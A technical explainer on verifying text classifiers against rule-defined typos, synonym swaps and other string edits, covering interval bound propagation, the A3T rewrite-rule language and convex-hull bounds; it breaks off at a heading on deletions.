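# Verifying text classifiers against user-specified string edits with abstract interpretation

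## What is being proved, and how interval bounds prove it

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review or a topic for a news story. Many classifiers are neural networks, and changing a few characters or swapping in a synonym can change the label they give. One response is verification. The user specifies which edits should not change the label, and a second program, the verifier, tries to prove that no text that those edits can produce from the original gets a different label.

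The approach developed over three papers. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) proved guarantees of this kind for typos and synonyms. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) added a language in which users can write their own edits, and a training method named A3T. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) presented ARC, a verifier for recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time. ARC also handles insertions and deletions.

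### One letter in a film review

Huang and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier on a fragment of a film review, "you 've seen them a million times", which it correctly marked as negative. Changing one letter, so that "seen" becomes "sern", flips the label to positive. HotFlip, a standard attack that uses the network's gradients to estimate which edits will do the most harm, missed this typo. The researchers found it by running the classifier on every string that their rules allowed.

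The rules were simple: any letter may turn into one particular neighbour on an American keyboard, and at most three letters may change. A list of rewrite rules like this, each with a budget δ (the largest number of times the rule may apply), is a specification. The set of all strings that it can produce from one input, the input included, is the perturbation space. Write S(x) for the perturbation space of a text x, y for its correct label, and F for the classifier. The property to prove is then

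F(z) = y for every z in S(x).

Since S(x) includes x, a classifier that mislabels x fails the property. The property covers only the strings that the rules generate, and the user judges whether those strings deserve the same label. For example, the synonym rules in the 2019 experiments could turn "fails loudly in execution" into "fails aloud in execution", which a careful reader might not consider equivalent.

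This is a much stricter requirement than handling typos well on average, which large language models can now do. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), reviewing earlier tests on misspelled text, reports that GPT-4 did best among the models compared and came close to human resilience. But a model that does well on average can still misclassify a particular sentence because of one typo, which the property rules out.

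### Why not try every string?

For the sentence above, trying every string is easy. It has 26 letters, so there are 26 ways to make one typo, 325 ways to make two and 2,600 ways to make three, which gives 2,952 strings including the original. In general, with n changeable positions, m alternatives at each and at most δ changes, the number of strings is the sum of C(n, k) · mᵏ for k from 0 to δ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from n.

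That sum grows quickly. Huang and colleagues report the largest perturbation space for any sentence in the test set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review sentences. With keyboard typos, it holds 206 strings at a budget of one, 21,116 at two and 1,436,026 at three. Synonym swaps produce smaller spaces, with a maximum of 5,136 strings at a budget of three, because a sentence has far fewer words than letters. AG News articles are longer, and their largest typo space has 260,282 strings at a budget of two, where the researchers stopped. By the same formula, a third typo would bring it to about 62 million strings for a single article, each needing its own run of the network.

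### From strings to boxes of numbers

A network first looks up an embedding for each character or word, which is a vector of numbers that represents it. The embeddings of the whole text are concatenated to form the input to the rest of the network. A substitution moves this input to another point in the same space, so a perturbation space made of substitutions becomes a set of separate points.

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary programs, runs a computation on a simple description of a set of values instead of on each value. The simplest useful description is an interval. In an example from the ARC paper, "movie" has the one-number embedding 0.1 and "film" has 0.15, and the interval [0.1, 0.15] represents both. The interval also contains 0.12, which is not the embedding of any word. A set that contains every value that can occur,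 and perhaps others, is called an over-approximation. For longer embeddings, the verifier uses one interval per number, and together the intervals form a box.

Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) applies interval bounds to synonyms by taking the smallest and largest embedding values among each word's synonyms. The computation grows with the length of the synonym lists, not with the number of possible sentences. However, the resulting box allows every word to change at once, whatever the edit budget. The box is also wide when a word's synonyms have embeddings that are far apart. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms closer together, the number of examples they could verify rose by as much as 33.2%.

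### Two rules and a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries such a box through the network layer by layer, replacing every number with a lower and an upper bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the two main rules for computing these bounds.

The first rule is for affine layers, which multiply inputs by weights, add them up and add a constant. Take y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, with each xᵢ between lᵢ and uᵢ. To make y as small as possible, put every input that has a positive weight at its lower end and every input that has a negative weight at its upper end. For the largest y, do the opposite:

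- lower bound of y = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative weights)
- upper bound of y = b + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over negative weights)

An equivalent form describes each interval by its centre μ and radius r. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of four.

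The second rule is for activation functions that never decrease, such as tanh or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The verifier applies the function to both ends of the interval, so ReLU takes [−1, 2] to [0, 2].

Suppose a toy classifier reads a review in which one word may be "movie" or "film", with the made-up embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1). Call an embedding's two coordinates a and b. The classifier has two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(2a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a). It scores "positive" as h₁ + h₂ + 1 and "negative" as h₁, and predicts the label with the higher score.

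| Quantity | "movie" | "film" | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | [1, 2] |
| b | 2 | 1 | [1, 2] |
| 2a − b | 0 | 3 | [0, 3] |
| b − a | 1 | −1 | [−1, 1] |
| h₁ | 0 | 3 | [0, 3] |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | [0, 1] |
| positive score | 2 | 4 | [1, 5] |
| negative score | 0 | 3 | [0, 3] |

The weight of b in the first neuron is negative, so the lower bound of 2a − b is 2·1 − 2 = 0 and the upper bound is 2·2 − 1 = 3. To certify the label "positive", the lower bound on the positive score must exceed the upper bound on the negative score. These bounds are 1 and 3, so the proof fails, even though there are only two words to consider and the classifier classifies both correctly.

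A positive score of 1 requires h₁ to be 0, while a negative score of 3 requires h₁ to be 3, so the two scores cannot occur together. We can avoid comparing them by subtracting the negative score from the positive score algebraically before computing any bounds. The difference is h₂ + 1, which lies in [1, 2], so it is always above zero and the proof succeeds. Gowal and colleagues do the same in real networks by combining the last affine layer with the comparison between labels.

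### Where the slack comes from

Each rule is exact when its inputs can vary independently, but they usually can't, so the bounds become loose. The textbook example is x − x for x in [0, 1], which is always 0. A verifier that bounds x and −x separately and then adds the bounds gets [−1, 1]. In the toy network, the bounds first became loose at the input, where a + b equals 3 for both words but interval arithmetic gives [2, 4].

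Richer shapes keep some of this information. A zonotope, for instance, writes every value as a sum of shared unknowns, so x and −x cancel to exactly 0. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) use a hybrid of boxes and zonotopes for this reason in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. They also warn that in deep networks the slack can grow exponentially, until the bounds overflow the computer's number format. Richer shapes also take more computation. For a network of depth l and width w, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), *SoK*, gives the work as on the order of lw² for intervals and lw³ for zonotopes.

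How much the slack matters depends a lot on the network. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on 30 verification problems for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Plain IBP proved none of them. A method that bounds each neuron by straight lines, and so keeps track of some dependence, proved 6, and a version that also tunes those lines proved 13. However, Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt to the bounds if its training penalises loose ones, which is the idea behind certified training.

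The second source of slack is the join, the smallest interval that contains two given intervals. The join of [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12], which includes values such as 5 that neither original interval contains. ARC needs joins because different edits can leave a recurrent network in different internal states at the same point in a text. Keeping every state separate would bring back the explosion in the number of strings, so ARC merges them into one interval and loses some precision.

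### What a certificate guarantees

This slack is tolerable because it only makes the bounds too wide. A verifier is sound if it never issues a wrong certificate. IBP is sound because whenever an input lies in the interval going into a rule, the true result lies in the interval coming out. For addition, if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ x′ ≤ u′, then l + l′ ≤ x + x′ ≤ u + u′. Applying the rules in sequence therefore gives final bounds that contain the network's true output for every string in the perturbation space. George and colleagues set out this argument in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step by machine, with one soundness condition per operation and an induction over the whole network.

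The one gap is that the theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, while deployed networks round. In 32-bit arithmetic 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, and in 64-bit arithmetic it comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a neuron that computes such a sum inside an image classifier, which was then 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. None of the verifiers they tried reliably caught it. IBP stays sound for a deployed network if it copies the exact order, precision and rounding of the deployed computation, which is possible only when that computation is deterministic. Unlike these sabotaged networks, an ordinary classifier with a comfortable margin between its scores is probably in little danger from rounding, though the usual certificate doesn't rule that danger out.

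When a proof fails, either some allowed string changes the label or the bounds were too loose to show that none does, and the verifier can't tell which. Li and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so exact methods aren't expected to stay fast on large networks. For text, it is possible to try every string when the perturbation space is small, which shows how often proofs fail on robust sentences. Zhang and colleagues took an ordinarily trained recurrent network for SST2, the two-label version of the film-review data, and allowed up to two deletions of words like "the" and up to two synonym swaps. ARC certified 4.6% of the test sentences, while exhaustive search showed that 68.9% were robust. So about two thirds of the failed proofs were for sentences whose label no allowed edit could change.

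Those two percentages are the network's certified accuracy (the share of test inputs for which the verifier proves the correct label over the whole perturbation space) and its exhaustive accuracy (the share that stay correct when someone tries every string). A third measure, HotFlip accuracy, is the share that stay correct under the HotFlip attack. For the same network it was 71.9%. The order of the three is no accident:

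certified accuracy ≤ exhaustive accuracy ≤ HotFlip accuracy.

The first inequality holds because the verifier is sound, meaning that every certified input is robust. The second holds because an input that is robust to every allowed string is also robust to the few that an attack tries, provided the attack follows the same edit rules.

The upper bound can be badly misleading. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level classifier on SST using HotFlip's attacks, and it scored 74.9% against HotFlip but only 25.8% under exhaustive search with up to three typos. This is why Zhang and colleagues, in the A3T paper, judge their models by exhaustive accuracy, which doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. When the perturbation space is too large to enumerate, exhaustive accuracy can't be computed, and only the lower and upper bounds remain. For the ordinary recurrent network above, they would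 place the true figure somewhere between 4.6% and 71.9%, a range too wide to be of much use.

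## A language of rewrite rules for describing edits

The typo rule in the film-review example let any letter turn into one keyboard neighbour, at most three times. In the A3T paper, Zhang and colleagues generalised this pattern into a small language that can also describe edits that make a text longer or shorter. ARC uses the same language. The later paper *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) also uses it to verify transformers, although its prototype handles only word duplication and synonyms.

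### Match, replace and budget

A text is a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet Σ. The symbols are characters if the classifier reads characters, and words if it reads words. A rewrite rule T is a pair of functions (φ, f). The match function φ takes a substring and returns 1 if the rule applies to it and 0 if not. In practice it is a regular expression, which is a compact pattern that picks out certain strings. The replace function f takes a matched substring and returns the set of strings that may take its place. A specification lists the rules with their budgets:

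S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}.

Here is one rule for each of the main kinds of edit. The first three work on words and the last two on characters.

| Edit | φ matches | f returns | Example | Symbols before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | a word that has synonyms | its synonyms | "movie" → "film" | 1 → 1 |
| Stop-word deletion | a word such as "and", "the", "a", "to" or "of" | the empty string ε | "the" → ε | 1 → 0 |
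| Duplication | any word w | w w | "pretty" → "pretty pretty" | 1 → 2 |
| Keyboard insertion | any character c | c followed by a neighbour of c on the keyboard | "film" → "filkm" | 1 → 2 |
| Adjacent swap | any two characters ab | ba | "film" → "flim" | 2 → 2 |

A replacement rule can also delete a word by replacing it with nothing, or insert a character by replacing an existing character with itself plus a new one.

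A rule can be applied any number of times up to its budget, including zero. Zhang and colleagues use the example "They are at school", with a rule that deletes stop words, here "are" and "at". A budget of one allows the original, "They at school" and "They are school". A budget of two also allows "They school". If a text has only one place where a rule can apply, raising the budget above one changes nothing.

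The match function takes only the substring as input, not the text around it. A character-level rule that can replace "nice" with "enjoyable" therefore also matches the start of "nicely" and can produce "enjoyablely". To avoid this, a user can make the rule match a longer substring that includes the surrounding spaces. Zhang and colleagues' software library is more flexible than the formal definition. Its users write one function that takes the whole text and returns the start and end of each match, and another that lists the possible replacements for each match, so both functions can use context.

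### Which strings a specification produces

With several rules in play, the definition has to settle whether one edit may act on the result of another. The A3T semantics rules this out. Take a text x = x₁…xₘ. A string y belongs to S(x) if there is a list of matches, each consisting of a start position l, an end position r and a rule number j, that meets four conditions:

1. Rule j really does match the substring x_l…x_r.
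2. No two matches overlap. For any two of them, one ends before the other starts.
3. Each rule j appears in the list at most δⱼ times.
4. Replacing every matched substring with one of the strings that its rule allows, and copying everything else unchanged, gives y.

All matches refer to positions in the original text, so the replacements happen at once, and each original symbol takes part in at most one edit. An empty list of matches leaves x unchanged.

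Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "This house is nice" and two rules, each with a budget of one. The first swaps two adjacent vowels. The second replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant". Counting spaces, the vowel rule matches only "ou", at positions 7 and 8, and the synonym rule matches only "nice", at positions 15 to 18. These matches don't overlap, so the two options for "house" combine freely with the three options for "nice":

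| | "nice" stays | "nice" → "enjoyable" | "nice" → "pleasant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ou" stays | This house is nice | This house is enjoyable | This house is pleasant |
| "ou" → "uo" | This huose is nice | This huose is enjoyable | This huose is pleasant |

"This house is plaesant" is not among the six because the adjacent vowels "ea" in "pleasant" aren't in the original sentence. To cover that typo, a user has to add "plaesant" to the replacements for "nice".

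In tools that chain edits, the order of the edits matters. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a library of 68 text edits for testing language models. Each call makes one edit, and the user feeds the output into the next call. Putting "hello world" in title case and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different string. Under the A3T semantics, the order of the rules does not change the perturbation space, and the verifier can treat each edit as a separate change to the original text. The bounds in the next section rely on this.

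### How fast the space grows

In a text of N characters, there are C(N − k, k) ways to choose k non-overlapping pairs of adjacent characters to swap. With 300 characters and a budget of two swaps, that makes 1 + 299 + 44,253 = 44,553 combinations of edits, including no edit. The number of distinct strings is a little smaller because swapping two identical letters changes nothing. For a budget of δ swaps, the count grows roughly like N to the power δ. When a specification has several rules, their counts multiply, apart from combinations whose edits would overlap, so the exponent is roughly the sum of the budgets.

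Suppose a sentence has 11 stop words and 15 other words with one synonym each. If the rules can delete up to two stop words and replace up to two of the other words, there are 67 × 121 = 8,107 combinations. The number is far larger for longer texts that a classifier reads character by character. If the swap rule above is combined with a rule that changes a character to one keyboard neighbour, and each has a budget of two, a 300-character text has nearly two billion combinations. At a million classifier runs per second, checking that one text would take about half an hour.

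In the ARC experiments, a specification that allows up to five duplications and five synonym swaps consists of two rules and two numbers, but the largest space it describes in the test set contains about 10 billion strings.

### Fixed lengths and smaller budgets

In the A3T definition, one rule may match substrings of different lengths and return strings of different lengths. In ARC, Zhang and colleagues require each rule to match substrings of exactly s symbols and return strings of exactly t symbols. The last column of the first table gives s and t. A rule is length-preserving when s = t.

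Under this restriction, the length of an edited text does not depend on where the edits fall. If rule j applies kⱼ times, the new length is the old length plus the sum of kⱼ(tⱼ − sⱼ) over all the rules. The longest possible result comes from using every lengthening rule as often as its budget allows and never using a shortening rule. With a budget of two duplications and two synonym swaps, a text can grow by at most two words.

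ARC also splits each specification by how often each rule applies. A rule with budget δ can apply 0, 1, …, δ times, so a specification with budgets δ₁, …, δₙ splits into (δ₁ + 1) × … × (δₙ + 1) cases. Take the text "to the movie", with one rule that deletes "to" or "the" and another that changes "movie" to "film" or "movies". With a budget of one each, there are four cases:

| Deletions | Substitutions | Strings | Length |
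|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | to the movie | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | the movie; to movie | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | to the film; to the movies | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | the film; the movies; to film; to movies | 2 |

Together the cases cover all nine strings in the perturbation space, and all strings within a case have the same length. ARC's recursion depends on these equal lengths to determine which word of the original text a recurrent network has reached after reading a given number of words of the edited text.

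However, a rule can't offer replacements of different lengths. Suppose a user wants to allow "movie" to become either "film" or "motion picture", at most once in a text. ARC's definition requires two rules for this, since one replacement has one word and the other has two. If each rule has a budget of one, a review that contains "movie" twice may change in both places, which exceeds the user's limit of one change.

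### Rules and edit distance

A more familiar way to limit changes to a text is edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A later section compares interval bounds with other certificates, some of which cover every string within a given distance. The comparison here between rewrite rules and edit distance is original analysis based on the definitions above, not a published result.

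Giving each rule its own budget can define a perturbation space that no single limit on edit distance describes. Suppose one rule changes any letter into any other, another deletes any letter, and each has a budget of one. From "cat", these rules produce "ha" by changing "c" to "h" and deleting "t". They can't produce "hot", which needs two substitutions, even though both strings are at distance two from "cat". Raising both budgets to two adds "hot", but it also adds "ho", which takes three edits, so the verifier has to prove more than the user asked for.

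In the A3T version of the language, one rule can put deletions, substitutions and insertions under a single budget. It matches any letter and returns the empty string, every other letter, and the original letter followed by any letter. ARC doesn't allow such a rule because of its fixed lengths, but a user can get the same effect from a union of specifications. For at most two edits in total, the user writes six specifications: three that give one kind of edit a budget of two, and three that give two kinds a budget of one each. A classifier is robust over the union exactly when it is robust over each part, so the verifier can check each part separately and issue a certificate if all six proofs succeed. A union also solves the "motion picture" problem, with one specification for each replacement.

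ARC's split by edit counts may allow a method that needs less computation. With three kinds of edit and a budget of two each, there are 27 cases, and only 10 of them involve two edits or fewer in total. A modified ARC could join the final states of just those 10, and its soundness argument would still hold because each case already has its own bounds.

Even with a shared budget, the rules don't quite match edit distance, because of the no-overlap condition. "Cart" becomes "carpet" with two insertions between the "r" and the "t". The insertion rule adds a letter to the right of the letter it matches, so both insertions would have to match the same "r", which the no-overlap condition rules out. A longer rule fixes this by matching one letter and returning it followed by two new ones, so that "r" becomes "rpe". Since one use of this rule makes two insertions, it belongs in its own part of the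 union, with a budget of one. Three insertions at the same place need an even longer rule. Inserting a letter at the start of a text needs a mirror-image rule that adds letters on the left.

A rule that matches the empty string between two letters may be a neater solution. Read literally, the A3T definition doesn't forbid such a rule, and its no-overlap inequality would even let two of these matches occur at the same position. However, none of the rules in the A3T and ARC experiments matches the empty string, and anyone who added one would need to check that the proofs still hold.

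The language can also draw distinctions that edit distance can't. Turning "nice" into "pleasant" takes eight character edits, but turning it into "vice" takes one. A limit of one edit therefore admits "vice" and excludes "pleasant", while a synonym rule does the reverse. Changing "house" to "huose" is two edits in Levenshtein distance but one use of a swap rule, which probably fits better with how people mistype. Rules handle rearrangement over long distances badly. To exchange the first and last clauses of a sentence, a single rule has to match everything from the start of one to the end of the other, and under ARC it must also specify how many words that is.

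### Rules for film reviews

The rules so far would suit almost any English text. For the ARC experiments, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a specification just for film reviews, after looking at which phrases were most frequent in the training reviews. It has five rules:

- Replace "this is", "this 's", "it is" or "it 's" with another of the four, at most once.
- Replace "the movie", "the film", "this movie", "this film", "a movie" or "a film" with another of the six, or do the same within the plural phrases "the movies", "the films", "these movies" and "these films", at most once.
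- Delete "one of" from "one of the most …" or "one of the …est", at most once.
- Duplicate a question mark or exclamation mark, at most once.
- Replace a word with a synonym, at most twice.

Every phrase in the first two rules is two words long, because "'s" is a separate word in the data, so neither rule changes a review's length. The second rule doesn't swap singular phrases with plural ones, which avoids sentences like "the movies is dull". The third rule depends on context, and can be written in ARC's form as a rule that matches four words, such as "one of the most", and returns the last two. The specification splits into 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 cases and can lengthen a review by at most one symbol.

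Whether these edits are harmless depends on the task. Dropping "one of" turns "one of the best films of the year" into "the best films of the year", which is a stronger claim. That doesn't matter if the only labels are positive and negative, as in the SST2 data on which Zhang and colleagues tested these rules. On the original five-point SST scale, it could reasonably move a review from positive to very positive. A rule therefore needs to preserve the correct label for a particular task, which is sometimes a weaker requirement than preserving meaning and sometimes harder to check.

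The user, not the verifier, makes that judgement. If the rules allow a string that deserves a different label, a classifier certified on that input is provably wrong about the string, and a classifier that labels the string correctly can't be certified on that input. The judgement has to hold for combinations of edits as well as for single ones. A stop-word list that included "not" would be an obvious mistake in a sentiment task, but combinations can cause less obvious problems. In an example from the ARC paper, two duplications and one synonym swap turn "this is pretty dicey material ." into "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material . .", and an ordinarily trained network changes its label from negative to positive. The network is wrong because the new sentence is still negative, but "becomes" is a poor synonym for "is", and the swap might change the correct label of another sentence.

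A language model can help check whether edits preserve meaning. Tran had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts and decide whether each pair meant the same. It judged the meaning unchanged for every pair with formatting, padding or normalisation edits (normalisation includes changes such as a different style of quotation mark). The figure was 74% for word-level edits, which include typos, dropped stop words and synonyms. It was 15% for edits that change the content on purpose, so the model's judgments distinguished these from the other edits.

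A rate of 0.74 might be acceptable for measuring average performance, but it should concern anyone who writes a specification, because a certificate has to hold for every string. The figure isn't a direct estimate of how often the A3T or ARC rules produce bad edits, since Tran's edits are different and the judge can err too. Still, it suggests that users should check a sample of the strings their rules produce, particularly those that use up the whole budget. Narrowing the rules, for instance by allowing only the closest synonym of each word, lowers the risk of a bad replacement but excludes other wordings that a real writer might use.

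## Bounding substitutions and swaps when the input length is fixed

Substitutions and swaps don't change the number of symbols in a text, so the embeddings of the original and edited texts are the same size and a verifier can subtract one from the other. Huang and colleagues (2019) used this subtraction to derive their bounds, as did Zhang and colleagues when they extended the bounds to swaps for A3T.

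### Why one interval per position ignores the budget

The synonym bounds in Albarghouthi's textbook give each position in the text its own box. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used such boxes in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Their specification has no budget, so every word of a film review may change at once, and the boxes suit it because they also let every word change. The median review in their data has about 10³¹ versions. The boxes are still loose when a word's synonyms have scattered embeddings, so Jia and colleagues passed the word vectors through a small trainable layer and computed the intervals on its output. Training could then move each word's synonyms into a more box-like arrangement.

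With a budget of two typos, the same box is far too large. Any letter could be one of the two, so every position needs an interval that covers its alternatives, just as it would with a budget of 200. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes the extreme case, where any character may turn into any other. Every interval then spans the whole alphabet and the box contains every text of that length, so a proof over it can succeed only if the classifier gives all those texts the same label.

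For synonym substitutions, the loss from ignoring the budget can be small. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network on SST-2 with plain IBP, which ignores the budget in such a network. It certified 78.2% of test sentences at every budget from one to six. A network trained with tighter bounds that do use the budget certified 79.0% at a budget of one. With a few close synonyms per word and each network trained with its own bounds, using the budget gained less than one percentage point. Character edits offer far more positions to change, and their alternatives needn't have similar embeddings.

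### Stretching the hull of single edits

Huang and colleagues avoid the box at the input. They start from the texts that are exactly one substitution away from the original, of which there are only M, and build a shape in three steps:

1. Compute the embeddings p₁, …, p_M of those texts.
2. Move each of them away from the original embedding x by a factor of δ, which gives the corners vᵢ = x + δ(pᵢ − x).
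3. Take the convex hull of x and all the corners, meaning every point that is a weighted average of them.

They call the result a simplex. It is the dilated hull of the original text.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why the hull covers texts with several edits. In the string "ab", "a" can become "z" and "b" can become "g", with a budget of two edits. Let x be the embedding of "ab", and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the embedding from the first and second substitutions. The embedding of "zg" is x + Δ₁ + Δ₂, which is halfway between the hull's corners x + 2Δ₁ and x + 2Δ₂. The hull therefore contains this embedding, so "zg" need not be enumerated.

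That saving matters more as the budget grows. For keyboard typos in SST, the verifier needs at most 206 points, including the original, even at a budget of three. Trying every string at that budget can take over a million runs.

If the network's first layer is affine, the verifier can bound each first-layer neuron by its minimum and maximum over x and v₁, …, v_M, without constructing their convex hull. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of these corners, so the neuron's value there is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, which can't be above the largest or below the smallest. If the activation function is increasing, as ReLU is, the verifier applies it to both bounds, then uses ordinary IBP for the remaining layers.

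For a single neuron with weights w, this reduces to a short formula. Let rᵢ = w · (pᵢ − x), which is how much the i-th single edit changes the neuron's value before the activation. Then:

- upper bound = value at x + δ × (the largest rᵢ, or 0 if none is positive)
- lower bound = value at x + δ × (the smallest rᵢ, or 0 if none is negative)

This requires M + 1 passes through the first layer and the equivalent of two passes through the rest of the network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the number of first-layer passes can reach the tens of thousands for long texts and large alphabets. For example, a 300-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 300 × 69 = 20,700 possible single-character substitutions.

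### When the hull is tighter than the box

Consider a string of ten symbols, each with the one-dimensional embedding 0. A substitution raises a symbol's embedding to 1, and the budget is two substitutions. The eleven corners of the dilated hull are the all-zero point and the ten points with a 2 in one position and 0 everywhere else.

| Quantity | True range | Box | Dilated hull |
|---|---|---|---|
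| Sum of all ten positions | [0, 2] | [0, 10] | [0, 2] |
| One position alone | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

The hull is exact for the sum, while the box is five times as wide as it needs to be. For a single position, the box is exact and the hull is twice as wide as it needs to be, because the factor of two doubles an edit that can happen only once at that position.

More generally, a substitution at each position can raise a neuron's value by at most some amount. The true maximum rise from up to δ substitutions is the sum of the δ largest of these amounts. The box bound is the sum of all of them, and sometimes more, because the box bounds each embedding coordinate separately. The hull bound is δ times the largest amount, so it is tight when many positions can raise the neuron by about the same amount and loose when one position can raise it much more than the others.

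This affects convolutional networks, whose first-layer neurons each read a short window of consecutive symbols. Huang and colleagues used windows of five symbols on SST and tested budgets of up to six. In the toy string, a neuron that sums a window of five has a true range of [0, 2] at a budget of two. The hull gives exactly that range, while the box gives [0, 5]. At a budget of six, the true range is [0, 5], which the box gives exactly, while the hull gives [0, 6]. Both pairs of bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound for each neuron. This combination is original analysis and doesn't appear in the 2019 or 2020 papers.

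Xu and colleagues go further and compute the exact range of any linear function of the embeddings under a budget, using a method called dynamic programming. To find the minimum, the algorithm reads the text from left to right and stores, for each number of edits j, the smallest total that is possible so far with j substitutions. At each new word there are two options:

- Keep the word, and add its contribution to the stored total for j edits.
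- Replace it with whichever synonym contributes least, and add that contribution to the stored total for j − 1 edits.

The smaller result becomes the new total for j edits. After the last word, the smallest total over j = 0, …, δ is the exact minimum. Taking the larger result at each step and the largest total at the end gives the maximum. On the ten-symbol string, this procedure returns [0, 2] for the sum and [0, 1] for a single position. The number of stored totals is about the length of the text times the budget.

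### Several rules at once

Zhang and colleagues extended the dilated hull to any specification whose rules are all length-preserving. Let x₁, …, x_m be the embeddings of all the texts that one use of one rule can produce, whichever rule it is. The corners are

vᵢ = x + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)(xᵢ − x),

and the hull contains every weighted average of x and these corners. The verifier has to list only single edits, even when the specification combines several rules.

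Their example is the string "cc" with two rules, each with a budget of one. One rule replaces a letter with the one before it in the alphabet, and the other with the one after it. Single edits give "bc", "cb", "dc" and "cd". Stretching these by a factor of 1 + 1 = 2 produces a hull that also covers "bd" and "db", which use both rules.

Adding up the budgets loses precision, as the example also shows. The hull contains "bb", halfway between the stretched versions of "bc" and "cb", although "bb" uses the same rule twice, which the specification forbids. When a harmless rule has a large budget and a disruptive rule has a small one, the sum allows the disruptive rule to be applied as many times as both budgets combined.

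The verifier could reduce this slack by finding, for each neuron, the largest rise that one use of each rule can cause, multiplying it by that rule's own budget, and adding the results. Suppose a synonym rule with a budget of four raises a neuron by at most 0.1 per use, and a swap rule with a budget of one raises it by at most 1. The combined hull allows a rise of 5 × 1 = 5, while the rule-by-rule calculation allows 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.4. This calculation is sound because no string can use a rule more often than its budget allows, and it needs no extra passes through the network. This is also original analysis.

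### The soundness theorem

Theorem 1 of the A3T paper states that the hull contains the embedding of every string in the perturbation space. Zhang and colleagues prove it as follows, where D is the total budget δ₁ + … + δₙ.

1. Take any string y in the perturbation space. Some list of k non-overlapping matches produces it, and since each rule stays within its budget, k ≤ D.
2. Let Δᵢ be the change in the embedding when the i-th of these edits happens alone. Δᵢ is zero everywhere except at the positions that the edit replaces.
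3. The edits affect separate positions and none of them moves any other symbol, so their changes add up: y = x + Δ₁ + … + Δ_k, where y and x now stand for embeddings.
4. Each edit has a corner vᵢ = x + DΔᵢ, which means that Δᵢ = (vᵢ − x)/D. Substituting this into step 3 gives y = (1 − k/D)x + (1/D)(v₁ + … + v_k).
5. The weights are 1 − k/D on x and 1/D on each of the k corners. None is negative, because k ≤ D, and they add up to 1. So y is a weighted average of corners and lies in the hull.

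This, together with the soundness of the first-layer bounds and IBP, means that a certificate holds for every string the rules can produce. The theorem is stated for "every specification", but the construction it refers to handles only length-preserving rules, and step 3 depends on that restriction.

The proof uses D only as an upper bound on the number of edits. If a rule can match a text in only one place, it can make at most one edit, so a verifier can count one for that rule instead of its budget δ. In general, the verifier can replace each rule's budget with the maximum number of non-overlapping matches for that rule, if that number is smaller. This shrinks the hull without changing the perturbation space.

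### A swap

Keeping the edited text whole also helps with swaps. Suppose a text has two letters, embedded as the numbers 0 and 1. The text is then the point (0, 1), and swapping the letters gives (1, 0). With a budget of one, the hull is the line segment between these two points, and the coordinates of every point on it add up to 1.

The box gives each position the interval [0, 1], so it contains the two real texts and also the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), in which one letter appears twice and the other is missing. For a neuron that adds the two positions, the hull gives the bounds [1, 1] and the box gives [0, 2].

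In a longer word such as "film", adjacent swaps allow "f" or "i" in the first position, "f", "i" or "l" in the second, "i", "l" or "m" in the third, and "l" or "m" in the fourth. The box therefore contains "iiil", which no number of swaps could produce.

The hull also preserves the sum at larger budgets. A swap adds some amount to one position and subtracts the same amount from its neighbour, so scaling the change by any factor leaves the total unchanged. With a budget of two, the two-letter example has a corner at (2, −1). This corner is outside the square, and neither coordinate is the embedding of a letter, but the coordinates still add up to 1. So a neuron that gives similar weights to neighbouring positions gets tight bounds on swaps, while a neuron that depends on only one position may get looser bounds than it would from the box.

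### Why the construction fails for deletions

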